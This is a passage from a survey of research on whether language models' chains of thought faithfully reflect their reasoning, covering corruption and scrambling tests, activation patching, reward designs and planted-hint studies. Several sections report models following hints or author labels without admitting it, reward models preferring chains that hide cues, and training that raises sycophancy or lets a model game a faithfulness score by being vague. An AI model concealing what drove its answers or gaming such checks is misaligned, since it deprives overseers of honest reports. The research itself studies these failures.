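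The o4-mini result is hard to believe. Every prompt still contained the film review, and there were only two possible answers. Even a model that guessed would have matched its earlier answer about half the time, but o4-mini did so in only 1.6 percent of single-sentence trials. Many of its replies may have had no readable answer, and the scoring could have counted these as changes. Reordering the sentences also changed 91 percent of its answers on the film reviews, although the order of the reasoning should matter little there. A similar fault had already appeared in the study's program for extracting answers about news topics. It gave Claude Opus a necessity of 73 percent, which fell to 3.5 percent after the error was corrected.

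Low necessity is ambiguous too. If a chain gives two good reasons for an answer, removing either one can leave the answer unchanged even if the model used both, as with the review that was both "dreadful" and "unwatchable".

Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out this explanation, but they misread their own inequality. They argue that if a chain contains k independent routes to the answer, necessity can be at most 1/k. They infer that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1 percent would require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd for a film review. The inequality actually implies that there are at most 1,000 routes. Two are enough to reduce necessity to zero if each works without the other.

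Their experiment with invented reviews is more informative. Claude Opus had a necessity of 3 percent for reviews with one clear cue and 35 percent for reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. DeepSeek-V3.2's necessity rose from 8 to 28 percent. Each model relied more on individual steps when no single cue settled the question.

### Where in the chain the influence lies

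Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for the step with the most influence. They corrupted a step, deleted everything after it and measured how much the model's confidence fell. Their margin m is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its score for the best wrong answer, scaled so that different models can be compared. The measure is

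100 × (m_clean − m_corrupt) / |m_clean|.

The result is 75 if corruption reduces the correct answer's margin from 4 to 1, and negative if corruption increases the margin.

The tests used three models with 7 to 9 billion weights and 100 questions per task. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B both had average scores of about 96, and Gemma-2-9B averaged 61. On logic puzzles about invented creatures, all three models were at least 99 percent accurate, but DeepSeek-Coder scored 84, Llama 21 and Gemma −52. Gemma's negative score means that corrupting its reasoning made its correct answers more secure, so those answers could not have depended on that reasoning.

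Ye and colleagues say that influence peaks 70 to 85 percent of the way through the chain and that later steps contribute little. In their detailed results, however, the peaks range from about 63 percent to the last step. For two of the three models on the logic puzzles, the peak is the last step, so there are no later steps that could have less influence.

Jia and Mu found the opposite pattern. Errors spread in 33.5 percent of cases when planted a quarter of the way through the chain, and in 22.5 percent when planted three-quarters of the way through. The results probably differ because Jia and Mu let the model keep writing after the edit, so an early error has more later steps to affect, while Ye and colleagues made the model answer at once, so a late corrupted step is the last thing it reads and may contain the answer itself. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) notes that models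 tend to follow an answer stated in a chain, most strongly when they are small.

Both studies tested Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K. Corruption removed 61 percent of the model's confidence margin when it had to answer immediately. When it could keep writing, it usually recovered, and corruption led to a wrong answer in only 3.9 percent of cases.

In long chains, the final part often has little effect on the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. For each chain, it located a point by which the text was already enough to reproduce the final answer. Corrupting the text before that point did far more damage than corrupting the text after it. In the later text, the model often appeared to question or recheck its answer.

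These tests measure how altering the text affects the output. Activation patching can instead alter the internal activity associated with a step. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) applied both methods to the same items to measure how much their results differ.

### Readers can't tell which steps matter

If the important steps were obvious from the text, none of this editing would be necessary. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether language models could identify them by reading. To measure a step's actual importance, they had the original model finish the problem 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it. The change in how often it reached its original answer is the step's advantage:

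advantage = p(original answer | chain up to and including the step) − p(original answer | chain before the step).

They counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95 percent confident that it changed this probability by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error and should check. The first time, this had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. The second time, it found a wrong sign in the position of a point, and the chance rose from about 52 to 94 percent.

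In Du and colleagues' main test, which used Qwen3-1.7B's solutions to maths problems, only about 2 percent of steps were consequential. Four models at least as large as Qwen3-1.7B then read the solutions and rated each step. The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, beat chance but scored only about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements.

Training the judges on measured examples helped, but they reached only 10 to 20 percent of the ceiling on correct solutions, compared with roughly half on solutions with wrong answers. Some of the success on wrong solutions may come from an easy clue, because the consequential step there is often the sentence that gives the answer.

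An LLM judge used to find the decisive step in a chain of thought can identify a step that looks important, which makes the explanation plausible, but it usually cannot determine whether that step changed anything.

A step can be necessary and still have almost no advantage. If a model would write a calculation in almost every attempt, reaching it barely changes the chance of success, so its advantage is near zero. Replacing the calculation with a wrong one could still ruin the answer. Advantage identifies steps where the outcome was still undecided, which are more common in difficult problems. Almost all solutions to the harder competition problems contained a consequential step, but far fewer solutions to GSM8K problems did.

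### Why the studies disagree about reinforcement learning

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores the model's answers and the model learns to produce outputs that score well. The reward depends mainly on the final answer. Researchers disagree about whether this training makes the written reasoning more faithful.

Basu and Chakraborty call reinforcement learning the strongest predictor of faithfulness among their models, but *RFEval* reports lower faithfulness scores after reinforcement learning. MiMo, a 7-billion-weight model, scored 60 percent after fine-tuning on example solutions and 46 percent after reinforcement learning was added. Olmo-3-7B's score fell from 61 to 51 percent. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised accuracy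 in Qwen2.5 models but did not consistently make the reasoning matter more to the answer. A small amount of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning could remedy this.

The two studies conflict partly because they define faithfulness differently. Both tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and its 70-billion-parameter Llama counterpart. In the step-removal test on GSM8K, the models had necessity scores of 91 and 93 percent, respectively. On the maths questions in *RFEval*, some of which come from GSM8K, they scored 33 and 31 percent. Both results can be correct, because a model may need its own steps and still silently discard a bad argument that someone else has inserted.

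Reinforcement learning may well encourage that habit of checking. In Jia and Mu's study, the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions rarely carried a planted error forward, even on tasks where its accuracy was low. Such a model would tend to score badly in *RFEval*, and it could also score badly on step removal because it could reconstruct the missing step.

The studies also differ in the quality of their evidence. *RFEval* compares versions of the same model, so training is the main difference between them. Basu and Chakraborty compare models that differ in many ways. Grok-4's developer has not disclosed how its reasoning mode was trained, so they classify it as not trained by reinforcement learning based on its behavior, then count its low score as support for their conclusion. Their DeepSeek models are smaller ones that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's written solutions, without a reinforcement-learning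 stage of their own. The remaining evidence comes from o4-mini, whose scores look unreliable.

There is therefore little evidence that reinforcement learning makes reasoning faithful. There is better evidence that it makes reasoning less faithful, but this evidence covers two small model families, and some useful error correction may be counted as a fault.

### Which models and tasks pass

Several of these studies had no matched control, so the table applies the standard for a pass only as far as the published results allow.

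| Model and task | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 assistant, algebra | Cuts and mistakes often changed answers; paraphrasing barely affected accuracy | Pass |
| 2023 assistant, easy science | Cuts almost never changed answers | Fail |
| Gemma-2-9B, multistep arithmetic | Wrong numbers spread in 64.5% of cases, wrong arguments in 18.6% | Pass |
| Gemma-2-9B, invented-creature logic | Corruption raised confidence in the correct answer | Fail |
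| DeepSeek-R1 distilled models (32B and 70B), GSM8K | Removing a step usually changed the answer; no reordering control | Probable pass |
| o4-mini, film reviews | Reordering had as much effect as removal | Unclear |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, film reviews and GSM8K | Removing one step rarely changed the answer | Fail on single steps; redundancy possible |

The results of these tests depend heavily on whether the model could have answered without its chain of thought. School maths problems and film review tasks are now too easy to reveal much about strong models, because a model that can solve a problem at once will rarely seem to need its reasoning. Problems that the model sometimes gets wrong make a better test.

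## What chain-of-thought corruption tests measure by mistake

A chain of thought usually states the answer as well as the reasoning behind it. If a researcher corrupts the sentence that gives the answer and the model answers differently, the model may have been copying that sentence. Corruption can also remove information or give the model a mistake to fix, and either can change the score without showing whether the model used its reasoning. These faults become more serious when researchers train models to score well on the tests.

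### The line that states the answer

The worked solutions in GSM8K end with a line such as "The answer is 24". In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) measured how much of the final steps' apparent influence comes from that line. In each trial, a model received the question and a complete solution, one third of which had been corrupted by swapping arithmetic signs and raising numbers by one. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights.

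| Part corrupted | With the answer line | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| First third | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Middle third | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Last third | 21.0% | 92.0% |

Corrupting the last third lowered the score by 76 points when the answer line was present and by 4 points when it was absent. Without the line, corrupting the middle did slightly more damage than corrupting the end. A researcher who tested only with the line would miss this and conclude that the decisive reasoning comes at the end. The detailed results cover 100 questions with the line and 300 without it, so the size of the fall from 76 to 4 is more trustworthy than the exact ratio of 19 to 1.

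The model needed the solution, since it answered only 6 percent of the questions without one. But with the answer line removed, it could usually still answer when any single third of the solution was corrupted. This redundancy also makes single-step removal hard to interpret.

When Garcia replaced the answer line with a filler sentence about verifying the computation, two other models began writing answers with a stray minus sign, such as −260 for 260. Phi-3-mini did this on 58 of 100 questions and Qwen 2.5-7B on 94. Corrupting the end of the solution now raised their accuracy, because it damaged the filler. With a more neutral filler, Qwen 2.5-7B still scored 27 percent before any corruption, compared with 61 percent with the answer line. On the 76 questions that this model answered correctly in both formats, corrupting the last third of the solution lowered accuracy by 97 points with the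 answer line and 11 without it. That agrees with the result for the smaller model, although selecting questions this way favours those the model can solve without the line.

Garcia also wrote 60 problems whose solutions do not restate the answer at the end. The early steps identify and name the quantities, and the later steps calculate with them. Corrupting the first third cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80 to 3 percent, while corrupting the last third cut it only to 70. The first third contains the quantities, not the answer, so this result is better evidence that a model uses the reasoning when it has no stated answer to copy than that sensitivity follows the answer text. The paper counts it as further evidence for the second claim.

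### Correct reasoning with a wrong last line

A more direct experiment leaves the reasoning correct and changes only the number in the last line. A model should then give the wrong answer if it copies that number instead of working from the reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy, correct last line | Accuracy, wrong last line | Gave the stated wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 97% | 28% | 63% |
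| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 96% | 94% | 1% |

The effect almost disappeared in the model with 32 billion weights. That model followed the wrong line on only one of the 70 questions it could not answer unaided, so its ability to answer the other 30 percent does not fully explain the result.

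The decline with size is less regular than it looks in the table, because Garcia used a more strongly worded wrong line for some models. With the same wording throughout, the Qwen 2.5 models followed the wrong line in 59 percent of cases at 7 billion weights, 6 percent at 14 billion and 1 percent at 32 billion. Fine-tuning to follow instructions does not seem to be why models follow the wrong line, since the 7-billion-weight model without that tuning did so even more often, in 90 percent of cases.

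Both the content of the last line and its position matter. When a wrong answer appeared in a header before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it only 2 percent of the time. In another control, a closing sentence with no number never led the model to the wrong answer. The effect also occurs outside arithmetic. On 150 commonsense questions with answers in words, Qwen 2.5-3B followed the wrong conclusion 76 percent of the time.

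A further experiment varied the reasoning and the last line separately. Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy was:

| | Correct last line | Wrong last line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

Correct reasoning adds 5 points in the first column, where Garcia is right that the answer line matters far more than the reasoning, but it adds 38 points in the second. The model was therefore using the reasoning too, though the stated answer often outweighed it.

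Much larger models seem to depend less on the stated answer. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, gave GPT-OSS-120B its own reasoning on AIME 2025 problems with every occurrence of the correct answer masked. Accuracy fell from 91 to 73 percent, so the stated answer helped, but the model could usually recover it from the rest of the reasoning. In another test, adding "Thus answer: 123." had no effect, even when it appeared three times as often as the correct answer. This test is milder than a wrong last line, because the correct answer stayed in the text and the false one was the same for every problem.

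### Writing a chain and reading one

In these experiments the model reads a finished chain, but a model writing its own chain has no final line to copy until it has written one. So even if a model copies the final line when reading a chain, the reasoning may still have helped it when it was writing the chain.

Garcia tested whether the answer was settled early by letting Qwen 2.5-3B write its own solutions to 200 questions, stopping it after each step and asking for the answer. Accuracy was 1.5 percent before any reasoning, 2 percent after one step, 14 percent after two, 27 percent after three and 56 percent with the complete chain. Accuracy after one step was only about 3.5 percent of the final accuracy. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this ratio was 4.1 percent.

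The early-commitment figure covers only the first step, so the test would miss an answer the model settled on halfway through. It is still good evidence against the idea that these models decide on an answer and then write a justification for it. The same model did copy when it read its own finished work. When it was shown chains it had written and solved correctly, but with a wrong last line added, it gave the wrong answer 69 percent of the time, about as often as with solutions written by people.

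Jia and Mu's edit left no later answer line for the model to copy, but removing single sentences, as Basu and Chakraborty did, can leave one. If a chain states its answer, every deletion but one leaves that statement in place, and the step that produced the answer will look unnecessary. This could explain some of the low necessity scores they reported for strong models.

### Controls for corruption tests

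Garcia proposes three checks for any corruption study:

- ask the question without the chain, and go on only if accuracy with the chain is clearly higher;
- record where the chains state their final answer;
- corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all the results.

If the chains state the answer in a fixed place, the researcher should repeat the test with that statement removed. If the result moves to another part of the chain, the original result came from the answer's position.

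The result of the question-only check depends on how the researcher asks for the answer. When Chen and colleagues removed the chain, DeepSeek-V3.1 still solved 46 percent of the AIME problems if it could write freely, because it worked them out again. It solved none when it had to complete the words "Thus, the answer is". A corruption test that lets a model write freely can therefore hide damage to the chain, so the question-only check needs to use the same answer format as the test. Forcing an immediate answer doesn't always prevent a model from answering correctly without the chain. On science questions with four options, the same model scored 47 percent with no chain, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

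### Patching the activity behind a step

Editing text always gives the model something odd to read, which activation patching avoids. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* uses a rule called flip-to-target, which counts a patch only if the model switches to one particular wrong answer that the researchers worked out beforehand. A looser rule would also count patches that merely disrupted the model.

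The puzzles use invented names, so the model cannot have learned the answers in training. Suppose the prompt says that Daxel's tutor is Grunkum, Grunkum's rival is Fobbit and Plenk's rival is Zorrin, and asks for the rival of Daxel's tutor. The model writes "Step 1: Grunkum" and "Step 2: Fobbit", then answers "Fobbit". In a second version of the prompt, Daxel's tutor is Plenk, so the model writes "Step 1: Plenk". The researchers record the model's activity at "Plenk", copy it into the first run at "Grunkum", and let the model continue. If the answer becomes "Zorrin", the model used the content of step 1. If it stays "Fobbit", the copied activity had no effect. Any other answer counts as disruption.

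The real puzzles needed between two and six such steps. For Qwen3-4B, the results at the main layer tested, the eighth of 36, were:

| Intervention | Switched to the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Editing the written step | 88.2% |
| Patching the original fact in the prompt (positive control) | 83% |
| Patching the written step | 76.9% |
| Patching a random other position (null control) | 11.3% |

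The written steps clearly pass the test. The patch had far more effect than the null control, and nearly as much as changing the fact the whole answer depended on. As expected, patching after the model had answered never changed anything.

The researchers compared text editing with patching step by step and concluded that text editing overstates faithfulness by 11.4 points. In 111 cases only the text edit produced the predicted answer, and in 14 cases only the patch did. They suggest that a model may reread an edited transcript and follow it, even if it would otherwise have reached its answer another way.

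But patching may also understate faithfulness. An edited word affects every layer of the network, while a patch replaces activity at only one layer and has to be trimmed when the two names differ in length. The positive control failed in 17 percent of cases, even though the answer depended on that fact. Failed patches probably account for some of the 11-point gap.

The methods differed most on the easiest puzzles, by 20.2 points on two-step puzzles compared with 6.6 points on six-step ones. Qwen3-4B's patching results stayed between 75 and 79 percent at every puzzle length. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, patching results fell from 68 percent on two-step puzzles to 30 percent on six-step ones, and text editing gave figures 9 to 19 points higher. For that model, the written steps mattered less on harder puzzles, which is the opposite of what Jia and Mu found when they compared sets of exam questions.

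The small model's figures come only from the 120 of 250 puzzles that it solved in the required format. Both models belong to the same family, and the puzzles require only looking up facts in the prompt. A model has more ways to recover from a changed step in a mathematical argument, so these percentages may not apply there.

### Rewarding a chain for affecting the answer

If a test measures whether reasoning matters, a developer might try to make reasoning matter more by rewarding high scores. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* does this with a measure called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). It cuts the chain after each token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes at one time, and measures how far the probability of the original answer is from its final value:

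CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T), with k running from 1 to T.

T is the number of tokens in the chain, pₖ is the probability of the original answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is its probability after the full chain. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Each distribution here has only two outcomes, the original answer and anything else.

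In an invented chain of four tokens, the answer's probability after each token is 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence between 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.53, so CIR is (0.53 + 0.53 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.27. If the probability had been 0.9 from the first token, CIR would be 0.

When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers, CIR fell on 19 of 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Many of those tasks did not need written reasoning. The researchers also measured Sufficiency of Reasoning, which is whether another model reaches the same conclusion from the chain alone, with the answer deleted, as when it is also given the question. Where both measures ended low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. Adding CIR to the reward raised CIR and kept accuracy about the same as with ordinary training.

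*CRoS* describes worse effects. Its researchers trained Gemma-3-4B on family-relation puzzles and number grids, and tried several corruption scores as extra rewards for correct responses. Models trained on the two truncation scores, CIR and early answering, wrote chains averaging 316 and 350 tokens, compared with 1,890 after ordinary training. An LLM judge rated 31 and 41 percent of their steps as informative, compared with 52 percent after ordinary training. Only about three in ten of their chains worked through to an explicit answer.

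According to the researchers, a model can raise its truncation score by leaving useful information out of its chain of thought. A vague chain makes the final answer partly a guess, and guesses differ depending on where the chain is cut, so the score rises even though the reasoning contributes less to the answer.

Rewarding sensitivity to planted mistakes also discouraged self-correction, because a model that notices a planted error and fixes it keeps its original answer, which counts against it. After training on this reward, 12 percent of chains contained signs of self-correction, such as "wait" or "actually", compared with 18 percent after ordinary training. On a number game called Countdown, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80 to 31 percent. Good error-checking looks like a fault in *RFEval* for the same reason, but here the training also reduces it.

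The two papers disagree about how much CIR harms accuracy. The first tested models on the tasks they had trained on, where *CRoS* also found little loss, with 32.5 percent accuracy after CIR training and 34.5 after ordinary training. *CRoS* found the large loss on new tasks, where CIR training gave 34.2 percent and ordinary training 41.8. But when models trained on the number grids alone, CIR did better than ordinary training on the new tasks, by 43.4 percent to 39.2.

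Short chains can be informative. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, cut a model's chain at 25, 50 and 75 percent of its length, gave each partial chain to other models to finish, and rewarded the first model when they reached its answer. A model cannot earn this reward by being vague. The chains became shorter, more direct and more readable. Rewarding agreement alone lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by an average of 3.2 points, since the other models could agree on a wrong answer. A separate round of fine-tuning on correct answers more than made up the loss. The full method also improved scores on tests of early answering and planted mistakes, which it did not reward directly.

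### Scrambling the steps

The remedy in *CRoS* is to change the order of the steps and leave their wording alone. The name stands for Causality Reward on Scrambled CoTs, where a CoT is a chain of thought. Each line counts as a step, and the score is

F = ℓ(s) − (1/M) Σⱼ ℓ(s̃ⱼ), with j running from 1 to M.

Here s is the original chain, s̃ⱼ is a scrambled version of it and M is the number of scrambled versions (two in the experiments). ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the original answer, given the question and a given chain. A frozen copy of the model from before training calculates ℓ, so the model in training cannot raise its score by changing how it processes scrambled text.

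Consider an invented four-line chain:

1. One ticket costs $6.
2. Four tickets cost 4 × 6 = 24.
3. The discount takes off 5, leaving 19.
4. The change from 50 is 50 − 19 = 31.

Suppose the model gives "31" a probability of 0.80 after the original chain, 0.50 after the order 3, 1, 4, 2 and 0.20 after the order 4, 3, 1, 2. If the answer is a single token, the three log-probabilities are −0.22, −0.69 and −1.61. The scrambled versions average −1.15, so F = −0.22 + 1.15 = 0.93. The original order made the answer about 2.5 times as likely.

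A scramble is useful only if it disturbs the order of the lines enough. The researchers measure this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of pairs of lines still in their original order minus the number reversed, divided by the total number of pairs. They look for scrambles that score 0.3 or less. In the order 3, 1, 4, 2, three pairs are still in order and three are reversed, so the correlation is 0.

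During training, the model writes eight responses to each question. Each correct response receives a reward for being correct, plus a bonus or penalty based on the rank of its F score, with values spaced evenly from −0.3 to 0.3. The ranking is essential, because using raw scores with a heavier weight gave an average accuracy across difficulty levels of 34.5 percent, below the 38.0 percent from ordinary training. Using ranks with that same weight gave 39.8 percent.

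The table shows the models' accuracy on five kinds of logic problems and games that they had not trained on. The researchers first used 100 problems of each kind, then 500.

| Extra reward | 500 problems in total | 2,500 problems in total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| Early answering | 34.2% | 34.3% |
| CIR | 34.2% | 35.4% |
| Planted mistakes | 43.0% | 41.9% |
| Sufficiency of Reasoning | 43.8% | 40.6% |
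| CRoS | 46.8% | 44.9% |

CRoS comes first in both columns, but its lead over ordinary training shrinks from 5.0 points to 1.3 in the larger test, and 1.3 points is about the size of the sampling error. Its advantage over the truncation rewards is much more certain. Its chains averaged 1,762 tokens, 54 percent of their steps were informative, and 74 percent of the chains reached an explicit answer. When a planted hint changed its answer, the trained model acknowledged the hint 34 percent of the time, up from 20 percent before training.

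The training also made the model more sycophantic and less willing to decline questions that have no answer. Its sycophancy score, averaged over the same four types of hint, rose from 0.106 before training to 0.218, the highest of any reward tested. On one set of unanswerable questions, its refusal rate fell from 11 to 4 percent, compared with 8 percent after ordinary training. The researchers suggest that a model that relies more on its chain of thought will also carry a bad answer from it into its reply.

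### Confounds in scrambling

Scrambling keeps each line intact but can move the answer. In the ticket example, the line containing "31" comes third in one scramble and first in the other. In one of Garcia's controls, accuracy was 94 percent when the correct answer appeared at the end of the solution, 53 percent when it appeared in the middle and 15 percent when it appeared at the beginning. A fall in probability after scrambling could therefore come partly from the answer's new position, even if the model ignored the rest of the chain.

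*CRoS* tested for something similar by inserting an answer-revealing sentence at different points in the chain. The CRoS score ranged only from 0.07 to 0.12, while early answering ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 and planted mistakes from 0.36 to 0.54. The paper presents this as evidence that the CRoS score is more stable. But the scores are on different scales. The CRoS score varied by a factor of 1.7, less than early answering at 2.7 but slightly more than planted mistakes at 1.5. Since the reward uses only ranks, these proportions may matter more than the absolute size of the ranges.

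A chain can also be essential to the answer and still survive scrambling. Chen and colleagues shuffled the lines of chains from three large models and required an immediate answer:

| Model | AIME, original / shuffled | Science, original / shuffled | Code, original / shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0% / 78.0% | 58.1% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 46.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3% / 90.9% | 71.2% / 71.2% | 50.3% / 43.4% |
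| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7% / 89.7% | 78.8% / 78.8% | 63.5% / 61.0% |

Without any chain, the three models solved between 0 and 4 percent of the AIME problems, so they needed the chain but not its order. Copying the answer explains only part of this. When the researchers masked the correct answer in GPT-OSS-120B's chains, shuffling lowered accuracy by another 2 points, from 73 to 71 percent. Shuffling lowered accuracy more on code, which contradicts the paper's summary that the drop was less than half a point in every domain.

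These figures count correct answers, whereas CRoS measures probability and could register a smaller effect. They still show that a low scrambling score does not prove that a chain is decorative. A chain that lists several independent reasons for a conclusion would also score low, even if the model used all of them.

Probabilities may not reflect the logic of a chain at all. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, used a model's confidence over a whole response to choose the best of ten attempts at each problem. Shuffling the steps before calculating confidence changed average accuracy by about 2 points, down for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B but up for Phi-3.5-mini. The confidence scores cover the reasoning text as well as the answer, so this result is only indirect evidence about CRoS, which scores the answer alone.

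Models can react to order even when it should make no difference. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025) reports that LLaMA models generally did 2 to 3 percent better on logic problems presented in sequence than on shuffled versions. A scrambling test therefore needs a null control, such as swapping two lines that don't depend on each other. It also needs a version that keeps any line stating the answer at the end while moving the others. If the answer's probability falls only when that line moves, the score reflects the answer's position rather than the reasoning.

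## Planted hints and labels: do models admit using them?

Researchers run corruption tests by changing a model's reasoning and observing its answer. In a cue test, they change the prompt instead and check whether the model's reasons mention the cue that changed its answer.

### Hints in exam questions

The model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a cue that points to one option, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". Among the cases in which the answer switches to D, the researcher counts how many chains of thought acknowledge the professor. The researcher excludes cases without this switch because they give no sign that the cue had any effect.

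Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Models of that time, such as GPT-3.5, followed the cues and wrote reasoning that did not mention them. Chua and Evans (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* When the professor's opinion switched the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. To count, a chain of thought had to indicate that the cue had changed the answer, not just repeat the cue. In one chain that passed, the model first favoured another option, then concluded, "I should respect the professor's choice".

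Reasoning models acknowledged less obvious cues less often. When a black square marked the correct options in a set of example questions and then marked an option in the real question, they acknowledged the square in 17 to 35 percent of the cases where they switched answers. When a user doubted a finished answer and asked "Are you sure?", almost no model attributed its change of answer to the user.

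Models sometimes switch answers for reasons unrelated to the cue. Chua and Evans found that models switched about 1 to 5 percent of their answers because of randomness and sensitivity to wording alone, compared with roughly 10 to 30 percent when given the cues. In the worst case, where those rates are 5 percent and 10 percent, half the switches could be unrelated to the cue.

Training may explain the gap between the two kinds of model. DeepSeek-R1's rewards depended mainly on correct final answers, whereas developers of ordinary models usually reward the whole reply, including the reasoning. Chua and Evans had no access to the developers' reward models, so they used GPT-4o as a substitute to score chains of thought. It preferred the chains that hid the cue. In one example, it gave 9 to a chain that hid the cue and 0 to one that admitted using it.

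*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used six kinds of hint and found lower rates. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25 percent of the time in the 2025 study, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more, they mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2 percent of the time.

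Young repeated the design with twelve open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. The models acknowledged the hint in 70 percent of 10,276 switched answers, ranging from 40 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of weights a model used per token explained little of this variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 percent, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests the score rose because the new hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the new standard for acknowledgement was looser.

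How often models appear to admit using a hint depends heavily on the scoring standard. Young scored the same chains in two ways. The first method counted any chain containing a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", as an admission, and sent only the remaining chains to a panel of LLM judges. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether each chain depended on the hint to reach its answer.

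| Hint | Phrase matching first | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer the grading program expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A leaked answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Models acknowledge the professor hint most often when measured by phrase matching, but it ranks second from last under the other method. A model can mention the professor in its chain of thought, then argue from the subject matter without ever connecting the professor's opinion to its answer.

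Whether a model appears to admit using a hint also depends on which text the researcher reads. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought, which users may not see, followed by a visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched 10,506 cases in which models followed a hint for hint-related keywords. These appeared only in the thinking in 55.4 percent of cases, in both texts in 32.4 percent, only in the visible answer in 0.5 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent. The 55.4 percent figure exaggerates how much the models hid. The keywords included ordinary words such as "consistent" and "evaluation", which can turn up by chance in thousands of words of thinking. The prompt also asked only for an answer, so a model that replied with a letter was not giving reasons. Still, researchers who read only a model's short visible explanation, as in the main studies of LLM judges,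 may miss hint use that the model mentions in its thinking.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) plants the hint inside the model's thinking. One planted thought is that the model should leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. As the title indicates, such thoughts changed the models' outputs, but the models did not admit it.

### Two rates for LLM judges

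For an LLM judge, the cue is usually a label on the answers it compares. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5, a collection of Reddit answers to factual questions, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. One sentence per answer stated who wrote it (a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source) or when (1950 or 2025). The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again. They report two rates:

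- the verdict shift rate, which they define as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels change places;
- the cue acknowledgement rate, which is the share of justifications that mention the label as a reason.

The published shift rates are calculated differently from that definition. GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 72 of 100 ELI5 pairs when the first was labelled new and the second old, and in 42 when the labels were reversed. The reported rate is the difference, 30 points. Flips towards the old label cancel flips towards the new one, so anywhere from 30 to 86 verdicts could have changed, and the rate is best read as a net preference for the newer label. Chance flips also tend to cancel, so the missing re-run control is less serious than it would be for a plain count of flips.

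If the two runs count as independent samples, the 95 percent interval for GPT-4o's preference is about 17 to 43 points. The interval for its 18-point preference for an expert over an unknown source also excludes zero. On ELI5, the gaps favoring humans over language models and language models over unknown sources were only 4 to 6 points. These gaps are too small to establish individually with 100 pairs, although they are all in the same direction.

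In no condition did either judge mention a label. Their justifications cited clarity, fluency or completeness instead.

### Six judges and six kinds of label

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives the net shift in percentage points, then the acknowledgement rate, for two of the labels on the LitBench stories. A positive shift is towards the newer story or the educated author.

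| Judge | Date label | Education label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 0% | 8 / 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 1% | 19 / 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 / 0% | 35 / 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 / 5% | 74 / 13% |
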